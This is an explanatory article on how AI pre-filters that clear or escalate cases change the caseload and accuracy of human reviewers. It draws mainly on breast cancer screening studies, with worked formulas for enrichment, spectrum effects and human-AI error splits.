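# How AI pre-filtering changes the caseload and accuracy of human reviewers

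## What an AI pre-filter does and how review teams are organised around it

An AI pre-filter scores every case before a person sees it, settles those that look easy and passes the rest to human reviewers. Organisations use pre-filters when they have far more cases than reviewers and most cases turn out to be harmless, such as healthy women's mammograms, legitimate payments and ordinary posts. The reviewers then see fewer cases, of which a larger share are positive or doubtful. Breast cancer screening is the clearest example because screening programmes have fixed reading rules and keep track of women after the examination.

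### One mammogram, two routes

Norway's screening programme, BreastScreen Norway, invites all women aged 50 to 69 for a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every two years. It uses double reading, in which two radiologists judge each mammogram independently. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) describe the procedure in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*. Each radiologist scores each breast from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either radiologist gives either breast a 2 ("probably benign") or higher, the examination goes to a consensus meeting, where the two radiologists discuss it and consult a third if they cannot agree. They then either dismiss the finding, which makes the woman's result negative, or recall her for further tests.

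If both radiologists had given a 1, the result would have been negative straight away, without a meeting. Negative results are sometimes wrong. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next scheduled one. A programme learns from these cancers what its readers may have missed, though not all of them are reading errors. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20 to 25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram to experts who knew what to look for.

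A second reader can catch cancers that the first misses. Of the 3,024 cancers that the Norwegian programme detected in screenings from 2006 to 2017, one of the two radiologists had scored 697, or 23%, as normal. About 50,000 examinations went to consensus meetings, where some 30,000 were dismissed; 117 of the women whose findings were dismissed later had an interval cancer. Two radiologists must read every examination, although more than 99% of the women have no cancer.

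With a pre-filter, software analyses a mammogram before any radiologist opens it and produces an AI score, a number that expresses how likely the case is to be positive. The screening programme sets a threshold beforehand, which is the score at which it treats a case differently. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews several such schemes. In one, a simulation from Malmö in Sweden, the commercial product Transpara scored examinations on a scale up to 10, and those scoring 3 or less counted as negative.

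Under that rule, a score of 2.5 would make the woman in the example a cleared case, one that the AI settles as negative and no person reviews. The second radiologist would never see the faint finding in her left breast, and her case would not go to a consensus meeting. A score of 6 would make hers an escalated case, one that the AI passes to human reviewers, and both radiologists would read it as before. People choose the threshold, and whoever sets it in effect decides thousands of cases without looking at them. The Malmö researchers picked 3 in advance to exclude roughly half of all examinations.

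### How to express accuracy

Four measures recur in discussions of such a workflow, and all four come from one small table. The table below shows the counts that Martiniussen and colleagues give for Norwegian double reading without AI.

| | Cancer within two years | No cancer within two years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 3,083 | 16,697 | 19,780 |
| Not recalled | 852 | 466,486 | 467,338 |
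| Total | 3,935 | 483,183 | 487,118 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are actually positive, here 3,935 of 487,118, or about 8 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of actually positive cases that the readers flag, here 3,083 of 3,935, or 78.3%. Specificity is the share of actually negative cases that they don't flag, here 466,486 of 483,183, or 96.5%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive. The radiologists recalled 19,780 women, of whom 3,083 had cancer, or 15.6%.

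The 3,083 in the table include 59 women who came back for tests, were told that nothing was wrong, and were diagnosed with cancer more than six months later. Counting them as misses, as a programme usually would, lowers sensitivity to 76.8%. Most published accuracy figures depend on small decisions like this.

Sensitivity uses only the women with cancer, and specificity only the women without it. Neither calculation therefore depends on prevalence, the proportion of women who have cancer. This is why people tend to treat both figures as properties of the reader that can be measured in one place and applied in another. Positive predictive value uses both groups, so it changes with prevalence even if the reader does nothing differently.

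A reader who requires less evidence before recalling a woman (a lower decision criterion) finds more cancers but also recalls more healthy women, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* (Taylor, Monga and colleagues, 2023) cites an evaluation of American screening, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, that found a sensitivity of 86.9% and a specificity of 88.9%. A strict comparison with Norway would be unwise because follow-up differs, but the pattern is what we would expect from readers who recall more readily.

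The threshold on an AI score plays the same role as a human reader's decision criterion. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes GEMINI, an evaluation of AI in the screening service around Aberdeen. GEMINI used a product with four preset thresholds, ranging from the most specific to the most sensitive.

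### Four ways to divide the work

The AI has the most authority where it clears cases that no human reads. It decides the low-scoring examinations, and radiologists decide the rest, alone or in pairs depending on the programme's usual practice. In some versions, the AI also decides the highest-scoring examinations. Sossavi and colleagues describe a Danish simulation in which examinations scoring below 5 counted as negative and those above 9.989 led straight to recall, both without a radiologist reading them, while two radiologists read those in between.

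A more cautious design keeps a human reader for every examination but uses one instead of two for most of them. In MASAI, a large Swedish trial, one radiologist read examinations that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists made the recall decisions. In a related design, the AI's result also counts towards the recall decision. In one of the GEMINI workflows, a radiologist reads every mammogram, and the AI replaces the second reader only when it and the first reader both find no reason for recall. This leaves the first reader's caseload unchanged and limits the second reader's to examinations that the first reader or the AI found suspicious.

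In the third design, the AI only labels cases. It marks a region of the image or displays a score, and radiologists still read every case and make every decision. This is also the oldest design. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first computer-aided detection software for mammography in 1998, and by 2016, according to Taylor and colleagues, American radiologists used such software for 92% of screening mammograms. The caseload does not change, but radiologists no longer judge from the image alone. The other designs often include labelling too. In MASAI, for example, radiologists also saw the AI's marks on examinations with a score of 8 or more.

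Finally, the AI may only reorder the queue, so that likely positives come first. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020) allows this type of device to notify clinicians that an urgent image is waiting, but not to mark the image or remove any case from the reading queue. The usual standard of care remains the default for every patient. Clinicians still decide every case, but the software influences when they do so. The risks listed in the FDA's rule include late treatment for a patient whose positive image the software fails to prioritise, and longer waits for patients whose images drop behind the flagged ones. Thompson, Samuelson and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Computed-Aided Triage (CADt) Devices Using Queueing Theory*, therefore measure the benefit of such devices by the time they save for patients who have the disease.

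Only the first of these designs produces cleared cases. The others are included because a programme that wants to reduce its workload has to choose among all the designs, and because each one changes which cases a reviewer sees, how many colleagues look at them, what the reviewer knows beforehand, or the order in which the cases arrive.

### The same arrangement elsewhere

A company's security software raises alerts about unusual logins or file transfers. An AI model closes the alerts that resemble routine activity, and analysts investigate the rest. At a bank, a model scores each card payment, lets nearly all of them through, blocks a few outright and holds some for an investigator. Both systems have the same structure as the screening programme, but true cases are usually rarer and there is no follow-up two years later to check whether the decision was right.

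Pre-filtering is most explicit in content moderation. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes large platforms as using two thresholds. The system removes a post if its expected harm is above the upper threshold and leaves it up if the harm is below the lower one. Posts in between join a queue for human review, and the system also chooses which of them a reviewer sees next. Large platforms have little alternative to filtering at their scale. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month in the spring of 2023 and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts per reviewer per month.

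When the system is an AI agent, meaning a system built on language models that carries out tasks in several steps, the review covers the agent's own decision. *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) describes a sequence of three tiers. A small, cheap model answers first. If its confidence in the answer is too low, a larger and more expensive model answers again, and if the uncertainty at either stage is too high, the question goes to a human expert. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026), the handover to a stronger model can happen in the middle of the reasoning, once the weaker model is unlikely to succeed.

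*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the last step, from machine to person, as a comparison of two costs. An agent that acts on its own decision risks the cost of an error, while one that escalates always incurs the cost of a person's labour. The agent should therefore escalate whenever its estimated probability of being right falls below a threshold set by the two costs. This rule depends on an accurate estimate, and an overconfident agent will escalate too few cases. The person at the end of such a chain sees an unusual selection of cases, because each has already proved too hard for one or more models.

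### Learning to defer and the fixed human

All the thresholds so far start from the AI: the case goes to a person because the score is high or the model is unsure. This leaves out the question of whether the person would do any better. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that builds that question into the training. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, explain it with a system that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. The system has two parts, which learn together. A classifier predicts whether the patient has pneumonia, and a "rejector" decides for each X-ray whether the classifier or the radiologist should have the final word. Training aims to make the error of the whole team as small as possible:

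team error = P(the AI decides and is wrong) + P(the person decides and is wrong)

Since radiologists have limited time, the designer can add a cap, for instance that no more than 20% of the X-rays may go to a person. Without a cap, and if errors are all that counts, the ideal rule is simple. A case goes to the person if

P(the person is right on this case) ≥ P(the AI is right on this case)

Suppose the AI is 70% sure of its reading of an X-ray, but radiologists get only 65% of such images right. A plain confidence threshold might send the X-ray to a radiologist, while a system that has learned to defer lets the AI decide. If the AI is 90% sure but the radiologist is right on 95% of similar images, that system sends the X-ray to her. The classifier can then focus on the cases radiologists find difficult and leave the cases they read reliably to them.

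To learn such a rule, the system needs an estimate of how accurate the person is on each kind of case. Mozannar and colleagues simplify this by modelling the human as "a fixed predictor", which gives the same answer to the same case every time, whether the case follows forty normal ones or four cancers in a row, and whether or not the person knows that an AI found it difficult. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, observed that most earlier work made this assumption. One advantage is that researchers can evaluate a scheme without running it. They collect the separate decisions of people and AI on all cases and then calculate how the combination would have performed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this practice with 259 clinicians.

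In Lykouris and Weng's model of content moderation, a human reviewer always recognises whether a post is harmful. That may be a reasonable simplification for a study of queues, but it leaves out human error.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) reports that most of the literature still assumes an expert's accuracy is fixed, though some recent work lets it depend on the person's workload so far. The paper's own system tracks whether the expert's latest answers were correct and adjusts what it sends. But the simulated experts in its experiments get better or worse over time regardless of the mix of cases they receive. This could describe a radiologist who tires by noon, but not one who reads differently because the normal mammograms have been removed.

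Screening research makes the same assumption. De Vries and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated workflows assume "that changes in workload do not affect reader performance". The Norwegian figures of 78.3% and 96.5% come from radiologists who saw about eight women with cancer in every thousand examinations and spent most of their day on normal images. A pre-filter removes many of those normal images. Accuracy measured on the old caseload may not hold on the new one, so this should be checked before anyone uses it to predict how many cancers, intrusions or frauds the combined system will catch.

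## Calculate how the filter changes the caseload

Three numbers determine the proportion of true positives in the reviewers' caseload: the prevalence before filtering, the share of negatives that the AI clears, and the share of positives that it clears by mistake. A screening programme can estimate all three by running the software on old mammograms with known outcomes. It would need to measure the difficulty of the remaining cases separately.

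### From three inputs to a new prevalence

In an illustrative programme of 10,000 examinations, 70 are from women with cancer. The AI clears 7,000 examinations, including 2 from women with cancer, and escalates the other 3,000.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 | 0.7% |
| Cleared | 2 | 6,998 | 7,000 | 0.03% |
| Escalated | 68 | 2,932 | 3,000 | 2.3% |

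The filter reduces the number of healthy examinations radiologists read for every cancer from about 142 to about 43. Cancer prevalence rises from 0.7% without the filter to 2.3% among the escalated cases, an increase called enrichment.

For the general formula, let p be the prevalence before filtering, a the share of positives cleared and b the share of negatives cleared. Escalated positives then make up p(1 − a) of all cases, and escalated negatives make up (1 − p)(1 − b), so

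prevalence after filtering = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

In the example, p is 0.007, a is 2/70 (2.9%) and b is 6,998/9,930 (70.5%). The numerator is 0.0068 and the denominator, which is the share of all cases that the AI escalates, is 0.30. The result is 2.3%.

The calculation is shorter in odds, meaning the number of positives per negative:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

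This is the standard rule for updating a probability after a medical test. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) gives the rule as pre-test odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio. Escalation is equivalent to a positive test result. The ratio here is 0.971/0.295, or 3.3, which turns odds of 1 to 142 into odds of 1 to 43.

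Higher prevalence among the escalated cases is not evidence that a filter is safe, because nearly all of the increase comes from clearing negatives, and wrongly clearing positives reduces it only slightly. Had the AI cleared 20 cancers among its 7,000 examinations instead of 2, prevalence among the escalated cases would still have risen to 1.7%. Radiologists would notice that they were finding cancer more often than before, but they could not tell from their own caseload that the AI had cleared 20 women with cancer.

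In *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study*, Bergan, Larsen and colleagues (2024) report real figures to compare with the example. They ran Transpara on 99,489 examinations from routine screening in Bergen and Stavanger. Clearing examinations with scores of 1 to 7 would have removed 70.8% of the examinations and 21 of the 688 cancers that radiologists had found at screening. Prevalence would have risen from 0.7% in all examinations to 2.3% in those that remained.

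Those 688 cancers exclude interval cancers. With these included, the same rule clears 85 of 883 cancers, which raises the share of positives cleared from 3.1% to 9.6% and a cleared woman's chance of having cancer from about one in 3,350 to about one in 830. Double reading also missed the 64 interval cancers that the rule clears, so the smaller count is the right measure of what the programme would lose compared with today. Including them gives a better estimate of a cleared woman's actual risk and of how many cancers no radiologist would get a chance to find.

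### Fewer, richer and harder

A caseload can become smaller, richer in true positives or harder to judge, and each change can happen without the others. Comparing different ways to shrink the same 10,000 examinations shows this.

| What happens to the 10,000 examinations | Left for reviewers | Cancers | Prevalence | Remaining cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 3,000 at random | 3,000 | 21 | 0.7% | Typical |
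| Remove 6,998 healthy and 2 cancer examinations at random | 3,000 | 68 | 2.3% | Typical |
| AI clears the lowest scores | 3,000 | 68 | 2.3% | Harder negatives |
| AI settles the lowest and the highest scores | 2,800 | 20 | 0.7% | Harder negatives and harder positives |

The second row removes healthy women at random, which isolates the effect of prevalence. Reviewers would see cancer three times as often, but each healthy examination would look no more worrying than before. Only someone who already knew the outcomes could filter this way. An AI removes the healthy women whose images look most clearly normal, so the third row has the same prevalence as the second but a harder caseload.

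The last row assumes that the AI also decides the 200 highest-scoring examinations, which contain 48 of the cancers. In total, it then decides about 71% of the positives and 72% of the negatives. According to the formula, prevalence does not change when these two shares are equal. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) simulated a system of this type on German data, and the examinations left for radiologists had a cancer prevalence similar to that of the whole population. Radiologists using such a system would see more difficult images, but not more cancers per hundred images.

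The remaining positives therefore become harder mainly when the AI removes the obvious ones. A filter that only clears low-risk cases leaves 68 of the 70 cancers for human reviewers, so the difficulty of the cancers as a group hardly changes. The few it removes are hard for the AI but may not be hard for people. *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (Lång, Dustler and colleagues, 2020) examined seven cancers that an early version of Transpara had scored 5 or lower. A panel of three radiologists, who knew the diagnoses, judged six of the seven clearly visible.

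The filter reduces volume by different amounts at different stages of the work. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use a viewer that displayed the AI's results. For 201,079 women, neither radiologist used the viewer, but the AI still analysed the images and tagged 53% of the examinations as normal. Those examinations accounted for only 25% of the consensus meetings and 15% of the recalls for follow-up tests. A programme that cleared them would roughly halve its first readings but keep most of its meetings and recalls.

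### Why the same reviewer raises more false alarms

Radiologists and the AI react to many of the same features. A harmless lump or a patch of dense tissue can raise the AI score and also make a radiologist hesitate. In *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019) found that 27% of examinations with benign lesions received the top score of 10, compared with about 10% of normal ones. In the Swedish data of Lång and colleagues, clearing scores 1 to 5 would have removed 53% of all examinations but only 28% of the false positives, a difference they attribute to human readers and the AI finding suspicious features in the same images.

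Two large data sets can be used to calculate how the filter would affect a reviewer whose behaviour stays the same. One is the German PRAIM control group. The other is from *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), in which Transpara retrospectively scored 117,709 Norwegian examinations from 2009 to 2018. In both, radiologists made their decisions without seeing the AI's results. The table gives false recalls as a percentage of women without a screen-detected cancer, calculated from the published counts. The cleared group is examinations with scores of 1 to 7 for Norway, and examinations the AI tagged as normal for Germany.

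| | AI would clear | AI would escalate | All examinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, Larsen and colleagues | 1.4% | 5.4% | 2.6% |
| Germany, Eisemann and colleagues | 1.1% | 5.8% | 3.3% |

The overall specificity of 97.4% is an average over easy cases, which the filter removes, and much harder ones, which radiologists still read. With a threshold like the Norwegian one, specificity on the remaining cases would be 94.6%, even if every radiologist judged every image exactly as before.

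At the Norwegian average of 2.6%, the illustrative programme would have about 258 false recalls among its 9,930 healthy women without a filter. A planner who applies the same rate to the 2,932 healthy women left after filtering will expect 76, but the rate for escalated examinations gives 158. False recalls still fall, because the AI recalls none of the women it clears, but by about 100 rather than 182. A manager who knew only the old average might also conclude that the radiologists had become careless, when only their caseload had changed.

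Medical researchers call this pattern the spectrum effect. A test is most likely to misclassify people who are close to its cut-off, so its accuracy depends on how many such people the group contains. Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that a test designed for the general population will have lower specificity and higher sensitivity in a group that doctors have already selected as higher-risk. They cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which specificity, where it varied with prevalence, fell by 0.1 to 0.5% for each percentage point increase in prevalence. In the Norwegian data, specificity falls by 2.8 points while prevalence rises by only 1.3. The fall is probably larger because the AI selects cases using the same images that radiologists then judge, whereas family doctors refer patients largely on the basis of other information, such as symptoms.

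All of these calculations change the caseload but assume that the reviewer judges cases the same way as before. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues made the same assumption, but warned that people who see cancer more often may also detect more of it.

### The mix depends on how the AI chooses

Screening filters clear the lowest-scoring cases. A system that escalates whatever it is unsure about, or that has learned to defer, chooses by a different rule. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, measured what three such methods pass on to people:

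- Selective prediction escalates a case when the model's highest predicted probability is too low.
- Compare confidence trains a second model to predict human error and weighs the two confidences against each other.
- Realizable surrogate trains the classifier and the rule for deferring together, as in the system for chest X-rays described by Mozannar and colleagues.

Their first task was to recognise a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in chest X-rays. Only 3.21% of the training images belonged to the minority class. With the threshold set so that the AI decided about 90% of cases, the methods escalated 38.1% (realizable surrogate), 46% (compare confidence) and 48.3% (selective prediction) of that class, compared with roughly 10% of all images. If the minority class was equally rare among the test images, it would make up between 12 and 16% of the human caseload, according to the enrichment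 formula.

So the minority class makes up a much larger share of the human caseload, but more than half of its cases never reach a person. The AI decides those cases itself, correctly or not. In the illustrative screening programme, by contrast, 97% of the cancers reach a radiologist. Two systems can therefore enrich the caseload by similar amounts while leaving people responsible for very different shares of the positives.

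Pesenti and colleagues then made one class progressively rarer in the training data of three other datasets: galaxy images in two classes, tweets in three (hate speech, merely offensive, neither) and everyday photographs in ten. At each step they retrained the system and let it escalate about a tenth of the cases. The table shows that class's share of the escalated cases at the start and when it was rarest.

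| | Realizable surrogate | Selective prediction | Compare confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxies | 51.3% → 89.7% | 53.2% → 91.2% | 45.9% → 67.4% |
| Tweets | 47.2% → 92.5% | 47.4% → 91.9% | 50.2% → 89.8% |
| Photographs | 5.6% → 29.9% | 6.8% → 27.3% | 6.5% → 33.0% |

A model tends to be less sure of a class it has rarely seen, so it sends more of that class to people. The mix of cases people review then depends on the training data as well as on how common each class is in the world. It also depends on the filtering method. On the galaxies, the compare confidence method produced a far less lopsided set than the other two. In the same paper's user study, people who received a lopsided set were less accurate on its more common class.

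### What to compute before deployment

The inputs to the formula vary between places and over time. Bergan and colleagues found that 94.8% of screen-detected cancers in Stavanger had a score of 10, but only 85.6% of those in Bergen, with the same software version. In the study by Larsen and colleagues, an update from version 1.7 to version 2.1 cut the number of screen-detected cancers scoring 1 to 7 from 32 to 10 out of 737, while the share of examinations in that range stayed at 68%. When Google's mammography AI ran at 12 British sites, the scores had shifted enough to require a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. A supplier's figures are thus a poor substitute for recent local cases, processed with the version that will actually run. From these, a programme should compute:

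- the share of negatives and the share of positives that the AI would settle, separately for each site and each type of equipment;
- the number of cases left at every stage, including meetings and follow-up tests;
- the prevalence among escalated cases, and the number of negatives per positive;
- the number of positives cleared, with and without those that came to light later, and a margin of error (the 7 missed cancers out of 68 in the Swedish study are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 18%);
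- reviewers' past false-alarm rate on the cases that the AI would have escalated, in place of their overall rate;
- all of the above again after a software update, new equipment or a change of threshold.

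## Check whether people succeed where the AI is unsure

A pre-filter gives people the cases the AI is unsure about, on the assumption that people will judge them better. This assumption can be wrong, because an image that misleads the AI may also mislead a radiologist. An organisation can test it on past cases before launch, provided it compares the accuracy of people and the AI on the cases the AI would escalate rather than on all cases.

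### Two sources of error

As in learning to defer, the combined system's errors are the AI's errors plus people's errors. If c is the share of cases that the AI clears, then

combined error rate = c × (AI error rate on cleared cases) + (1 − c) × (human error rate on escalated cases)

Where the AI also settles some cases as positive, its mistakes on those belong in the first part. If the AI decided everything, the first part would stay the same, and the AI's own error rate on the escalated cases would replace the human one in the second. Subtracting one total from the other gives the benefit of escalation:

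reduction in error rate = (1 − c) × (AI error rate on escalated cases − human error rate on escalated cases)

Escalation therefore reduces errors only if people beat the AI on the escalated cases. Their average accuracy does not appear in the formula.

Suppose the AI clears 700 of 1,000 cases with 99% accuracy, making 7 errors. On the other 300, it would be 78% accurate and make 66 errors. The human reviewer was 92% accurate on the old, unfiltered caseload.

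| Who decides the 300 escalated cases | Errors on cleared cases | Errors on escalated cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI | 7 | 66 | 73 |
| A person who is 92% accurate on them | 7 | 24 | 31 |
| A person who is 80% accurate on them | 7 | 60 | 67 |
| A person who is 75% accurate on them | 7 | 75 | 82 |

A person who is 92% accurate overall may get 97% of the easy cases right but only 80% of the hard ones. Human review of the hard cases would then prevent 6 errors, or one for every 50 cases reviewed, rather than the 42 a planner would expect from the 92% average. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a review costs. If the person is less than 78% accurate on the hard cases, human review adds errors.

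The same person working alone on all 1,000 cases would make 80 errors. The combination improves on that only if the AI makes fewer errors on the cleared cases than the person would. In the third row both conditions hold, and the combination makes 67 errors, compared with 73 for the AI alone and 80 for the person alone. This is called complementarity, where people and the AI make their errors on different cases and so do better together than either does alone.

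When positives are rare, the calculation has to be done separately for missed positives and false alarms. In the illustrative screening programme from the previous section, software that cleared all 10,000 women would be 99.3% accurate but miss every cancer.

### Decision referral in breast screening

Leibig and colleagues proposed this division of work for mammography in 2022 under the name decision referral. In their simulation, the AI decides the examinations with the lowest and highest scores. They set a lower threshold so that 97% of cancers scored above it, and an upper threshold so that 98% of healthy examinations scored below it. A radiologist decides the examinations in between without seeing the AI's result. The team set both thresholds on one set of German examinations and then tested them at two screening sites whose images the software had never processed.

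| At the two new sites | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures, but adding it improved both because it outperformed the radiologist on the examinations where it was confident, and the radiologist decided the rest. The simulation assumes that radiologists accept every confident AI result, even when it is wrong. The data include only cancers that screening detected, so the results can't count any that the AI would have found but both radiologists missed. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study.

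A confident score can still be wrong. In August 2025, Sarah Verboom and colleagues at Radboud University Medical Center in the Netherlands published a version in *Radiology* that measures uncertainty separately from the probability of malignancy. In *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, Verboom explains that neural networks tend to be overconfident, so the probability of malignancy alone is not always a good guide to certainty.

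The team compared several measures of uncertainty. The best was the entropy of the mean probability of malignancy in the most suspicious region of the image. For a probability p, entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The uncertainty is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 when p is one half. If it is above a set threshold, two radiologists read the examination as usual, whatever the AI's score. If it is below the threshold, the score alone determines whether the woman is recalled.

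Verboom and colleagues applied this rule to 41,469 past examinations from Utrecht. They chose the thresholds using data from half of the women and tested them on the other half. The AI decided 38% of examinations. The combined system found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 6.7 for standard double reading, and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000, compared with 23.9. The AI alone, set to find about as many cancers, would have recalled 52.8 per 1,000.

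The uncertainty measure picked out the examinations that the AI read less accurately. The area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the AI gives a randomly chosen cancer a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy examination, was 0.96 where the AI was certain and 0.87 where it was uncertain. Confident AI decisions would have missed only one cancer that screening had detected, and one of the two original radiologists had also scored that examination as normal.

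Radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations where the AI was uncertain, Verboom says in Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*. She describes "some overlap with what radiologists find difficult". That puts the Dutch radiologists closer to the 80% row of the example than to the 92% row. They still found more cancers in this group than the AI did at the same specificity, so escalation helped, but an estimate based on their average accuracy would have overstated the benefit. Cancer was less common among uncertain examinations (8.6 per 1,000) than among certain ones (9.8 per 1,000), so a higher share of cancers does not explain the difficulty. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to receive an uncertain result.

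### Send people the cases where they have an advantage

If people and the AI find many of the same cases hard, the AI's uncertainty is an incomplete guide to where a person will help. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, estimated both sides. Their task was to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness, in photographs of the retina. For each image they calculated

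triage score = predicted human error − predicted AI error

The AI decides the images with the highest scores, and doctors decide the rest. The researchers trained two more neural networks to make the two predictions. One predicts whether doctors will disagree about an image, and the other predicts whether the diagnostic AI will differ from the doctors' grades. For the final test, the researchers used images whose grades several doctors had agreed on after discussion.

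Doctors working alone were wrong on about 5.5% of images and the AI on 4%. The best division of the images between them lowered the error rate to 3.5%, even though doctors had a lower chance of error than the AI on only about 5% of images. Comparing only the average error rates would have favoured removing the doctors.

Part of the improvement came because the simulation used the effort doctors saved on images the AI took over to get extra opinions on the rest. A clinic that used the saved time for something else would not get the full benefit. In the worked example, clearing 700 of 1,000 cases leaves enough time for about three opinions on each of the other 300, if hard cases take no longer than easy ones.

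Routing by the AI's uncertainty alone also beat both the doctors and the AI, but by less. Ranking images this way identified 35% of them on which the AI made no errors, and ranking by the predicted difference in error raised that share to 44%. Ranking by the actual difference, which is known only in hindsight, worked much better than either method. Better predictions of who will be wrong could therefore help more than a slightly better diagnostic model. Doctors' disagreement is an imperfect stand-in for their error, because an image they all misread in the same way looks easy.

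Mozannar and colleagues object that in this approach developers finish the diagnostic model before considering the human reviewers. They instead train the model and the routing together, but this needs a human decision and a true answer for every training case, which are expensive to collect. A programme that buys a finished product can usually change only the routing.

### Which cancers each side misses

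Until recently, there was little evidence on whether people succeed where the AI is unsure. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Zeng, Houssami and colleagues, 2024) found seven suitable studies of AI errors in screening, three of which described the cancers the AI missed. Several larger comparisons have appeared since.

Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection*, reports on 42,236 examinations that Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues analysed retrospectively. One radiologist found 46.9% of the cancers, the AI 48.6%, and the two together 60.2%, compared with 51.7% for double reading. All the figures are low because they include cancers that doctors diagnosed only later. If "together" means that either of them flagged the case, the numbers imply this breakdown:

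| | AI found it | AI missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found it | 35.3% | 11.6% |
| Radiologist missed it | 13.3% | 39.8% |

If their misses were unrelated, both would have missed about 27% of the cancers, but both missed nearly 40%. Some of this overlap is unavoidable. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of Swiss women with interval cancers and saw nothing abnormal in 68.9% of cases, even in hindsight.

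A pre-filter cannot achieve the whole gain from 46.9% to 60.2%. That gain requires the radiologist and the AI to both examine every case, with a flag from either one being enough. In this study, that arrangement also lowered specificity from 97.7% to 95.8%. When the AI only clears low-scoring cases, a woman is recalled only if the AI escalates her case and a radiologist then flags it. If the AI clears a cancer that only a radiologist would have found, it is missed. Cancers that only the AI would have flagged go to a radiologist, who may still miss them.

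The main danger of such a filter is missing cancers that only people find, and a low threshold keeps their number small. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* (2025), clearing the 70% of Norwegian examinations with the lowest scores would have missed 1.8% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening.

A small average loss can still be concentrated in one type of cancer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) added the AI system Transpara to normal double reading for 15,356 women in Germany. Radiologists read without seeing its results, and every examination it gave the top score of 10 went to the consensus meeting. Of 115 cancers, the AI alone found 10 and radiologists alone found 13. Nine of the AI's 10 were invasive, all of a type that usually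 grows slowly. The radiologists' 13 included four triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type.

Eight of those 13 cancers had a score of 9, and one examination scored 10 because of a finding in the wrong breast. A filter that cleared scores of 1 to 7 would therefore have cleared only four of the 115 cancers. Three of those four were triple-negative, and the whole study included 12 triple-negative cancers.

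Several studies agree about lobular cancer, which tends to spread through the breast in thin strands and may form no clear lump:

- Lehnen and colleagues report that the AI found 13 of 14 purely lobular cancers, while the average radiologist found 7.
- In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026), at least one first reader missed 6 of the 15 lobular cancers, and the AI missed 2.
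- *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors* (2026) covers women who developed cancer in the second breast. Of the 66 cancers that only the AI found, 8 were lobular, compared with 1 of the 38 that only radiologists found.

The evidence on tumour size conflicts. In the German study, the AI found 36 of 39 invasive cancers measuring up to 1 cm, while the average radiologist found 28. *An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite with a different product. The cancers that its AI missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those that people missed. The study compared only 26 cancers, and it counted a case as missed by people if even one of several readers had cleared it.

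The type of cancer also varies between studies. RSNA's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* describes a Korean study of 1,097 cancers in which the AI missed 14%. It missed hormone-receptor-positive cancers most often. The slow-growing cancers in the German study belong to this broad group. Radiologists judged 62% of the missed cancers visible enough to act on, though they had missed about a third of them too.

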